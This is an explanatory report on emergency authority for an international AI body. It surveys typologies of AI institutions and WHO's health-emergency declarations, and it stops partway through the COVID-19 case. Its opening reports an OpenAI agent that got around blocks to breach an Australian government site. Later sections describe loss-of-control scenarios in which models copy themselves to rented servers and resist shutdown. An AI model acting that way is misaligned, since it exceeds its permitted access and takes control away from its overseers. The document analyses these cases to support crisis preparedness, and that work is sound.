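# Emergency powers and rapid-response authority for an international AI body

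## What emergency authority is and what it would be for

An international body has emergency authority when states have given it some power to act, or to call on them to act, faster than ordinary diplomacy would allow. States have created such powers for epidemics, nuclear accidents, oil shortages and threats to peace, but they have not set up a body with such powers for advanced AI. Suppose a government discovers a dangerous AI system running on computers in its territory and has reason to think the same system is active in several other countries. It can call its police, the company that built the system, or an ally, but nobody has the job of establishing that this is an emergency for all the countries involved. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an article on planning for AI crises, treats the question of who should decide this as open. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*,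 Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) considered the usual candidates, including the UN, the OECD and the EU, and found none that yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

A mild version of the problem came up in 2026. In June an AI agent (a program that carries out a task step by step with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI got into an Australian government statistics portal. The agent was looking up answers on the internet during an internal test and got around the blocks it met, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, conceded that the government's own systems had missed the breach and that the agent may have affected three more government websites, according to Reuters'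 *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). He announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 23 September, which is presumably how most other governments heard of it. On the same day, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon escape human control, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

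The damage in Australia seems to have been small. OpenAI found that its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. However, the warning might not have come any sooner if the agent had been doing something worse.

### Five powers

Calls for an AI emergency body often treat five largely unrelated powers as one. An example from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish them. An unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud servers. The paper uses the case to work out what a single government would need. If the servers were in four countries, an international body could respond in several quite different ways.

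The body could do no more than receive notifications from states about what has happened, check that they are genuine and pass them on. Or it could make a declaration, a formal finding by an authorised person or organ that an emergency exists. A declaration gives every government the same answer on whether there is an emergency, and it may unlock a fund or powers under national law, but it does not itself shut down any servers. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

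The body could also issue recommendations, for instance that states get the cloud companies in their territory to search for the copied model and suspend the accounts that run it. A state may lawfully decline a recommendation but not a binding order, so binding orders raise most of the political difficulty. An order normally binds the state and not the cloud company, so the government that receives it still needs a domestic law that lets it compel the company, and engineers who know which machines to turn off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand, which they treat as something the world has yet to build. They want it because they think the present course will probably end in catastrophe. Whether or not they are right about that, an order to suspend even one model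 would depend on some of the same means.

Last, the body could send assistance, meaning people, equipment, money or expertise. In an AI emergency this might be a team that can trace the copies, or spare computing capacity for a hospital network that has gone down.

A body can hold any one of these powers without the rest, because each burdens states differently, and a state that would readily accept one may refuse another. Notification requires a state to give up secrecy and may embarrass it. A declaration can frighten investors and customers whether or not the country concerned agrees with it. An order takes a choice away from the state. Assistance costs the sender money, and the receiver has to let foreigners look inside its systems. The powers can also interfere with each other. If a government expects its report to lead to an order against its leading AI company, it has a reason to report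 late, so there is a case for having different bodies receive reports and issue orders.

An international organisation has the powers that its member states give it, normally in a founding treaty, and few others. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN also has powers that its Charter does not spell out, where it needs them to do its work. But in 1996 the court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons, reasoning that the agency's field covered the weapons' effects on health but not their legality.

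In emergencies, the timing of states' consent probably matters more than its form. States can consent in advance by ratifying a treaty that lets an official or a council act later without asking them again. This allows a fast response, but states give such consent reluctantly and limit it with voting rules, opt-outs and expiry dates. States can instead consent case by case, an arrangement that is easy to agree to but may take too long in practice.

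The weaker powers do not have to wait for a treaty. Chatham House, the London institute that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, points out that organisations can use crisis protocols within their existing mandates. Its examples are the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and the UN's office for digital technology. Such a protocol can set up a contact point or get the right people onto a call, but it cannot create a duty to obey, because neither organisation has the power to impose one.

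Orders would therefore need new law, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the states that matter most would accept it at present. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If change comes, they expect a crisis to cause it. These are good reasons to be pessimistic about an international inspectorate with enforcement powers, but they are much weaker objections to a system for reporting emergencies, because a state can report an escaped model without opening its own models to anybody.

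### AI incidents and AI emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not it calls for action across borders. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, uses a slightly narrower definition. It limits "incident" to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and classifies near misses as "hazards". A definition for emergency use should include near misses, because an event that almost caused harm in one country may be about to cause harm in another.

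An AI emergency is an AI incident, or the threat of one, so serious and fast-moving that states must act together before ordinary procedures could finish. The Australian breach was an incident and crossed a border, but on the evidence so far it was not serious enough to be an emergency.

An emergency also differs from a disaster in that it can begin before anyone is harmed. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster by the damage already done, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The escaped model on its rented servers may not have hurt anyone yet, and joint action is most useful in the hours before it does. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalating before any harm has occurred: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm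 is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. Its list of events that should raise the alarm at once includes the escape or theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over its system, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They then ran ten incidents through a flowchart of eight criteria to see which would call for international coordination. Five did, but only one, a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, triggered immediate escalation. The other four qualified because the flowchart let the team count many related events together, such as sexual deepfakes, where no single image would have qualified. The team chose the ten incidents to cover different areas of risk, so the proportions don't show how common each kind is. But they suggest that plenty of AI harm needs international attention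 without being an emergency.

### Misuse, loss of control and cascading failure

AI emergencies come in three broad kinds, and they call for different responses.

Misuse means that people use an AI system to cause harm. *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that South Korea's president spoke of public anxiety in October 2026, after it emerged that hackers had used an AI system to carry out recent attacks there. If the same hackers had hit banks in ten countries over one weekend, that could have been an emergency. There would still have been culprits to pursue, and perhaps a company able to cut off their access.

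Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The standard example is an escaped model, especially one that makes a new copy of itself whenever someone closes one of its accounts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The paper separates adversarial cases, where the system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise them. For adversarial cases, it recommends escalating steps, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and even power.

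A cascading failure can happen without anyone misusing AI or an AI disobeying its instructions. Wilkinson and colleagues raise the possibility that the main AI providers could all fail at once and take banks, hospitals and food distribution down with them. The urgent task would then be to get systems running again, roughly the reverse of the response to an escaped model. Trying to contain an escaped model could also cause a cascading failure. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down digital or power infrastructure to contain an AI could wreck supply chains and cut off life support. Anyone with authority to order a shutdown would want to know which kind of emergency they faced, but in the first hours they might well not know. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* lists the difficulty of tracing an AI-driven event to its cause as one of the special problems.

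Existing institutions are probably better prepared for biological and cyber threats than for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues rated the capabilities governments would need across a range of scenarios, and judged that states could partly rely on existing institutions for the first two but mostly could not for the third. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if even one were missing. The team treats its results as tentative, since it rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice. Still, joint international action ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures decisive enough to stop a crisis, which ranked containment of deployed systems first and suggests that coordination helps with most crises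 but may not end them.

### How much speed matters

The usual argument for emergency authority is that AI agents can act with little or no human involvement, so a failure or an attack could grow into a crisis sooner than in other fields. Gruetzemacher thinks some loss-of-control events could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. If so, an international committee would also be too slow, and the response would have to consist of automatic circuit-breakers installed beforehand, like the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange. An international body could help states agree on such devices and deal with the aftermath, but it could do little during such an event.

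Other emergencies would leave hours or days to respond, and a body could make a difference if it learned of them in time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A body that could decide within an hour might therefore still be acting on news two days old. In the Australian case, the delay came from the time taken to notice the breach and then to investigate it before telling anyone, so a faster procedure for declaring emergencies would not have shortened it.

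Some harms hardly need a rapid response. Gomez and colleagues describe "standing conditions", harms that continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm is serious and worldwide, but an alarm triggered by it would sound constantly, and people would soon ignore it. The paper recommends watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Ordinary regulators can do this and have time to do it properly.

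### Six questions for every case

Some planning has begun within countries. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Planning between countries is harder, because governments can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether events have crossed it, and the disagreement can block joint action. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that states need to know well before an emergency who will act, and with what authority and resources. Six questions help assess how far any existing or proposed arrangement has settled these matters. They apply to each of the five powers separately, since a body may pass on a notification within an hour but need a month to agree on an order.

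1. Who decides? It may be one official, a panel of experts or a vote of member states, and the person who raises the alarm need not be the one who rules on it.
2. On what trigger? The trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that must be met before anything follows. It may require actual harm or only the threat of it.
3. How fast? The clock should start with the event itself, so that the count includes the time before anyone reports it.
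4. With what binding force? States may be free to ignore the result, or obliged to explain themselves if they do, or obliged to comply.
5. With what resources? A body may have staff on call, money in a fund and equipment in a warehouse, or it may have to ask for all of these once the emergency has begun.
6. Who ends it? Lawyers have long worried about emergency powers that outlive the emergency. Some arrangements have a sunset, a rule that ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it, and others leave the ending to whoever declared the emergency in the first place.

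## Where the typologies of AI institutions leave emergencies

Since 2023, several groups of scholars and officials have listed the jobs that international institutions might do for AI, such as setting safety standards or checking that states keep to them. These lists, called functional typologies, matter because people use them to design institutions. The UN's advisory body on AI, for instance, preferred to ask which functions the world needs before asking which existing organisation to copy. If a list omits emergencies, an institution built from it will probably have no staff or procedures for them.

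*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known typologies, lists eight functions and divides them among four possible institutions, but emergency response is not one of the eight. Four of the functions concern research and its benefits: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data. The paper comes closest to emergency response in a footnote about developers, who might monitor their released systems and respond to unforeseen risks. Ho and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, so they were not claiming that emergencies don't matter.

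The other main lists do mention emergencies, but in different places. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, the fifth of which is "stabilization and emergency response". According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the UN's advisory body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, published an interim report on 21 December 2023 that listed seven functions. The sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), treated emergency response as a possible future task.

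The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the view that no single organisation will govern AI. It expects a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members, and gives it four functions. Crisis response comes under the fourth, collective security. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online map of existing agreements, lists emergency response as one of seven "building blocks".

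| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | United Nations advisory body | Carnegie Endowment | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus | Building scientific understanding | Part of technical cooperation |
| Norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | Interoperability; standards, safety and risk frameworks | Setting standards and harmonising regulations | Red lines; safety standards |
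| Checking and enforcement | Possibly the same organisation | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Reporting and peer review; compliance and accountability | Split between standards and collective security | Compliance mechanisms |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | International joint research | Collaboration on data, computing power and talent | Part of sharing access and benefits | Part of technical cooperation |
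| Access and benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Help with development and use; the same collaboration | Sharing access and benefits | Benefit sharing |
| Emergencies | No separate function | Stabilization and emergency response | Part of the sixth function in 2023; a possible future task in 2024 | Part of collective security | Emergency response |

Four of the five typologies have a place for emergencies, but there is often little in it. The Future of Life Institute looked for existing international initiatives for each building block and graded them. It found some for every block except emergency response and compliance mechanisms. Its map is undated and describes the UN's scientific panel on AI as forthcoming, so it may well have missed steps that states took in 2026.

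### Warnings but no orders

Maas and Villalobos group three different jobs under stabilization and emergency response. One is to find and reduce weaknesses in a system before anything goes wrong. Another is to stabilize relations between states so that none enters a military conflict over AI by accident. Only the third, early warning and a coordinated response, deals with emergencies themselves. It includes "creating common knowledge of an emergency", which means that every government knows there is an emergency and knows that the others know it too. A formal declaration is one way to do this.

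The model therefore covers notification, something close to declaration, and coordination that would presumably work through recommendations. It does not include a power to give orders, and neither do the precedents that Maas and Villalobos found in the literature: the Financial Stability Board, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, and Interpol's red notices, which are police alerts whose legal weight each country decides for itself. Assistance is also largely missing. Maas and Villalobos set aside relief organisations, such as the World Food Programme and the International Committee of the Red Cross, because hardly anyone had proposed them as models for AI.

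Hardly anyone had proposed a warning body either. Maas and Villalobos describe only two proposals under this model, compared with well over a dozen under the enforcement model. One is an observatory to help governments prepare for new technologies, and the other is a "Geotechnology Stability Board", which would coordinate national regulators and could also end up censoring uploads of highly dangerous models. Censoring uploads is the only power proposed under this model that resembles stopping a dangerous system. The review lists the two precedents that look most useful for early warning, the World Health Organization's emergency declaration and the nuclear notification procedure of 1986, among examples that writers on AI had not yet taken up.

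However, the few proposals under the heading understate what people had suggested. Maas and Villalobos sort each proposal mostly by its main purpose, so parts of an emergency system appear under other models. The enforcement model includes an agency that would, among other things, give early notification of emergencies. It also includes a treaty, proposed in 2013, under which a body of experts could find "reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research, and states would then have to regulate or temporarily ban it. That treaty has a trigger, a formal finding and a binding consequence, which is more than either proposal under the emergency model offers. The regulation model includes a unit inspired by an early-warning system for food safety, and the scientific consensus model includes a global database of incidents. The literature of 2023 contained most of the parts of an emergency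 system, but nobody seems to have combined them.

Maas and Villalobos also suggest that a single institution might combine some of the models, such as emergency response with scientific and political consensus-building. They do not suggest combining emergency response with enforcement, though an order to shut down a system would need both. This fits the rest of their description, in which an emergency body mainly warns and convenes governments.

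The Carnegie Endowment regards the OECD's tracking of AI incidents as a start, but expects that the world will soon need an arrangement that includes more countries and "takes action in response to threats". Its models are the Financial Stability Board, which runs early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund, and the World Health Organization, which has a response network of over 250 technical institutions and a centre for outbreak intelligence with a presence in more than 150 countries. Nothing else in the five typologies comes as close as the response network to a standing supply of experts whom a body could send to a country in trouble. But the Carnegie Endowment leaves open who would decide on joint action and whether states would have to comply.

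The Carnegie Endowment's most unusual model is planetary defence, the international effort to spot asteroids that might hit the Earth. It applies this model to the risk of human extinction from AI. Experts disagree widely about that risk, but Carnegie reasons that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies an insurance policy. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the estimated 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, and none of them is on course to hit us. They have found only 42 per cent of the 25,000 or so larger than 140 metres, any of which could destroy a city. States pay for this search, share the observations and rehearse their response, though none has suffered such a disaster in modern times.

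The asteroid analogy supports funding detection and exercises before the first AI emergency. It helps less with the hard parts of the problem, because nobody owns an asteroid or gains by hiding it, and its path can often be predicted years ahead. An escaped model has an owner with a reputation to protect, and the first government to learn of the escape may have reasons to keep quiet.

The Carnegie Endowment also suggests that the body responsible for scientific assessment should alert the world to new dangers in real time. Separating the alarm from the response might make states more willing to report, but it would also add a handover when time is shortest.

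### How the UN's proposal shrank

The UN's advisory body did not develop its sixth function into a recommendation, although its terms of reference allowed it to make detailed proposals for a new international agency. Its final report of September 2024 recommends seven initiatives, none of which would run an emergency response: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a fund, a framework for data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest.

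The closest thing to emergency reporting is in the policy dialogue, which would meet twice a year. States could voluntarily share significant AI incidents there that had "stretched or exceeded" their agencies' capacity to respond. This would help governments learn from each other's failures. But a state whose agencies were overwhelmed in January might not report it until the summer, when it would no longer need help.

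The final report also has a chart of the seven functions, which labels the sixth "Reporting and peer review" and gives no sign that it once involved emergencies. The label may be only an abbreviation, so the text is better evidence of a change of mind. According to the United Nations report, consultations after the interim report produced two objections to the "harder" functions, which included monitoring, verification, stabilisation, response and enforcement. States would need treaty obligations before they could set up institutions for such work, and nobody had yet made the case for doing so. The advisory body added that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and it chose to concentrate on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

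These are sensible reasons not to propose an inspectorate with enforcement powers. They are less convincing for emergencies, because the weaker emergency powers do not need a treaty. Some of those consulted wanted much more, asking for an entity with "muscle and teeth". The report does not consider in any detail a middle course, such as a year-round voluntary system for urgent alerts.

Emergency response still appears in the report's closing reflections on a future AI agency, which the advisory body did not recommend creating yet. Such an agency might coordinate "emergency responses" to AI safety incidents, investigate reports and verify that states keep their obligations. The body also suggested signs that it might be time for states to start building the agency, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person,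 company or state, and indications of superintelligence.

These are triggers for founding an institution, not for declaring an emergency. States that wait for one may found the agency too late, because an uncontrollable system could itself be the emergency they needed it to handle. Maas and Villalobos note critics' point that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI agency, took a long time to acquire its powers. States established it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it did not receive stronger verification powers until 1997.

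The advisory body warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. It proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue, with a group of experts to monitor for threats. This might help states recognize earlier that they need an agency, but it would not shorten the negotiations to create one.

### Why emergencies get so little room

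Nobody who drew up these lists tried to explain why they cover emergencies so briefly, so every explanation involves some inference. Five seem worth considering, and the support for them varies widely.

The UN Security Council can give binding orders when it finds a threat to peace, but the idea that it would deal with an AI emergency is almost pure inference. The literature mostly mentions the Council as a way to enforce rules made by others. Maas and Villalobos report a proposal for an AI enforcement agency that could, in extreme cases, call on the Council to authorise force. The United Nations report mentions the threat of Council action as one reason the IAEA's nuclear inspections carry weight. In both cases the Council would act against a state that had broken its obligations. Neither passage suggests that the Council would manage an AI accident, which might involve no such state.

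A second possibility is that states guard their sovereignty. The advisory body comes close to saying this when it mentions missing treaties and a lack of appetite, although it is discussing hard powers in general and a costly organisation, not emergencies in particular. Sovereignty probably explains much of why the final UN report kept the voluntary parts of the function and deferred the rest.

Concern for sovereignty does much less to explain the academic lists, because scholars were willing to propose things that states would hate. Maas and Villalobos found that proposals for enforcement were "particularly widespread", and one described the agency it proposed as functionally equivalent to a world government. Ho and colleagues included monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. A warning system requires far less of states than either. The Carnegie Endowment saw serious obstacles to an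 inspection agency and to export controls, and thought a crisis-response mechanism might be more feasible in the short term. If concern for sovereignty had shaped the academic lists, one would expect emergency warning to be near the top.

The next explanation is that experts prefer prevention because a response may come too late. This has some written support, but Maas and Villalobos present it as an objection that critics might raise, not as their reason for saying little about emergencies. They suggest that once a dangerous system is in use, countermeasures that depend on international institutions might be very difficult to organise or far too slow. The advisory body also worried about acting too late but concluded nearly the opposite, that the world should prepare before the threat appears.

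The worry that a response would come too late is strongest for emergencies that are over in minutes. Others would leave more time. After a failure of hospital computers, for example, a response would still be useful weeks later. The risk of being late is therefore a fair reason to spend more on prevention than on response, but not a good reason to leave response out.

Emergency powers may also go unnoticed because they sit inside treaties, while the typologies list institutions, but this explanation doesn't fit the health and nuclear procedures well. Both belong to large organisations that Maas and Villalobos list. The scope of their review gives the explanation some support, since they leave out treaties that work without a distinct organisation and recommend them for further research. They don't say that they missed emergency powers as a result, so that would be an inference.

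A more plausible version of this explanation is that an emergency power is often a few articles in the rules of a body that spends most of its time on something else, so people who sort organisations by their daily work tend to miss it. The IAEA, probably the organisation that writers on AI governance cite most, is a good example. In the proposals and critiques that Maas and Villalobos collected, it serves as a model for inspections, a nuclear fuel bank, a network that spreads safety knowledge, and missions that advise countries on protecting nuclear sites. They list its procedure for reporting a nuclear accident to other countries among the neglected examples.

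The best explanation for this gap seems to be that the typologies start from ordinary tasks, although this too is an inference. Ho and colleagues began with broad aims, such as spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising regulation and making development safe, and asked what work each aim required. That method naturally leads to routine work like research, standards and monitoring, but not to the question of what happens when the standards fail. Literature reviews have the same gap because they can only sort what others have proposed.

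Timing may also help explain why the typologies give emergencies little attention. The Carnegie Endowment observes that crisis mechanisms have often emerged after crises, and gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in April 2009 during a financial collapse. In 2023, AI had caused no comparable disaster that would have led people to think about warning systems and emergency response.

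A 2026 study by Mengesha and colleagues offers a rough test of this explanation. They started from crises instead and ranked joint international action near the top of their priorities. The comparison is loose because the study concerns capabilities more than institutions, but it suggests that emergencies are missing from the earlier lists mainly because of the question those lists were written to answer.

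## The World Health Organization's power to declare a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has probably the most developed power in international law to declare an emergency, and its Director-General has used it nine times since 2009. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, which states rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 had spread for months before China reported it to WHO. WHO's members adopt the Regulations at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, and the Regulations then bind every member that does not object by a deadline. Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them, so this method makes it much easier to get nearly every state's consent in advance. WHO's online overview *International Health Regulations* lists 196 countries as parties.

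### From an outbreak to a notification

A government that learns of an outbreak first has to work out whether it must report it. The treaty text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes a flowchart for this, known as Annex 2. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza go straight to notification. For everything else, officials ask four questions:

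1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the flowchart's questions. Suppose a hospital has six patients with a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify. Nobody has died, but the event is unusual because the cause is unknown. If the disease is spreading locally and the first patient had just come back from abroad, there is also a risk of international spread, and the state must report. Under the guidance attached to the flowchart, an event can count as serious even if there are few or no human cases so far, and enquiries from foreign officials or journalists count as a sign that restrictions may follow. The trigger therefore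 covers threats as well as harm, and a health ministry can apply it before it is certain.

A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Under a separate annex, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A state can therefore take three days to notify the WHO after national authorities receive a report and still comply with the rules, in addition to the days or weeks before a doctor notices anything unusual.

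Governments may prefer to say nothing, so the Regulations also let WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists and charities. WHO must raise such a report with the government concerned before acting on it, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses this help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other states. Other governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find that infected people or contaminated goods have crossed a border.

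States that report promptly get some protection. WHO generally keeps their information from other governments until the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO confirms that the disease has spread internationally, or there is evidence that local control will probably fail. This lets a government get help before facing publicity. It seems to be one of the easier parts of the system to copy for AI.

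### Who declares, and who can object

The Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, and a notification alone does not make it one. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what WHO should recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency, and then the Director-General decides. The affected state may put its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the decision.

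The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee for each event, choosing suitable members from a roster of experts. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The committee only advises. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

The Director-General ends the emergency once the event no longer fits the definition, after consulting the affected states and the Emergency Committee. An affected state may propose ending it but cannot require this. The declaration itself has no expiry date.

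### What a declaration changes

When the Director-General declares an emergency, no state is obliged to close or open airports, send doctors, share vaccines, pay for anything or take any other action. The Director-General must, however, issue temporary recommendations, which WHO's text defines as "non-binding advice". These can range from very little to quarantine, screening of departing travellers and even refusal of entry.

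Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. This last limit can be weak in practice. The Director-General declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 that is still in force, and WHO has repeatedly renewed its recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of two assemblies.

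States may also go further than WHO advises, provided they have scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would do. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, unless a recommendation covers the measure. It must review the measure within three months, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. The Regulations provide no penalty for a state that ignores these rules. States may depart from WHO's advice but must explain why, which puts the Regulations in the middle of the range of binding force.

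WHO can offer an affected country experts and other assistance, but the country has to request or accept the help. Funding is a weak point. WHO had no contingency fund for the first days of a response until 2015, and it still has to appeal to donors for anything larger once an emergency is under way.

### Nine declarations

| Event | Declared | Ended | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|---|
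| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | Cases known in only a few countries |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | Renewed spread threatened eradication |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | More than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | Clusters of birth defects, with a suspected link to the virus |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | At the committee's fourth meeting |
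| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | A week after the committee divided |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Against the majority of the committee |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | On the day the committee met |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | Before any committee met |

Committees also met about Middle East respiratory syndrome ten times between 2013 and 2015, and about yellow fever in 2016, but neither disease led to a declaration.

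### H1N1 in 2009: the charge of overreaction

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new influenza virus in patients in Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared an emergency within days, on 25 April. On 11 June she raised WHO's influenza alert to phase 6, the highest level, indicating that a pandemic was under way. The alert scale was separate from the Regulations and measured how widely a virus had spread, not how dangerous it was.

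The disease was mild for most people, but governments had bought large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated around six million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Cohen and Carter, in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), reported that experts who had helped to write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, which made it difficult to answer suspicions about them.

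Chan replied that she had based her decisions on how the virus was spreading and that commercial interests had played no part. In 2011, a review committee of outside experts, convened by WHO and led by Harvey Fineberg, found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping secret the names of its emergency committee members, which WHO now publishes.

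Whether this was a false alarm is debatable. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. A 2013 WHO-sponsored study estimated that the virus had killed about as many people as an ordinary influenza season, but that more years of life were lost because more of the dead were under 65. Chan also had to decide in April, when early reports from Mexico suggested a much deadlier disease.

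The most expensive consequences came from WHO's announcement of a pandemic (phase 6), not from its emergency declaration. Several European governments had signed contracts years earlier that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO announced a pandemic. WHO itself had no power to order anyone to buy vaccine. An advisory alert can still be costly when governments have tied automatic commitments to it, and its designers may not know what others will tie to it later.

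### Ebola in 2014: the charge of delay

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014, about three months after the first infection. By the end of the month Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, had called the outbreak's geographical spread unprecedented. In June it warned that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August, when WHO knew of about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths in four countries. More than 11,000 people eventually died.

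The Associated Press obtained internal documents and reported in 2015 that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. Some worried that it would anger the affected governments, harm their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The Regulations require the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, but they do not list governments' displeasure as a reason to wait.

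Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, doubted that an earlier declaration would have helped much. He told the Associated Press that one might expect a declaration to bring money and staff, but that countries had reacted to this one by restricting travel. But an independent panel commissioned by WHO and led by Barbara Stocking found in July 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency.

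Both could be right. The declaration did attract attention, and in September the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. But WHO had cut its emergency staff and budget before the epidemic and had little to send when it declared the emergency. It responded to the criticism by creating a single emergencies programme and the contingency fund. The panel had also proposed an intermediate alert that would let WHO warn countries sooner without declaring a full emergency, but states did not adopt it.

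### COVID-19 in January 2020: a week's hesitation

WHO learned about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, when its China office found a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, about a day later than the Regulations allow. The 2005 Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports, and this provision worked more or less as intended. Without it, WHO would have had to wait for China to report the cases.

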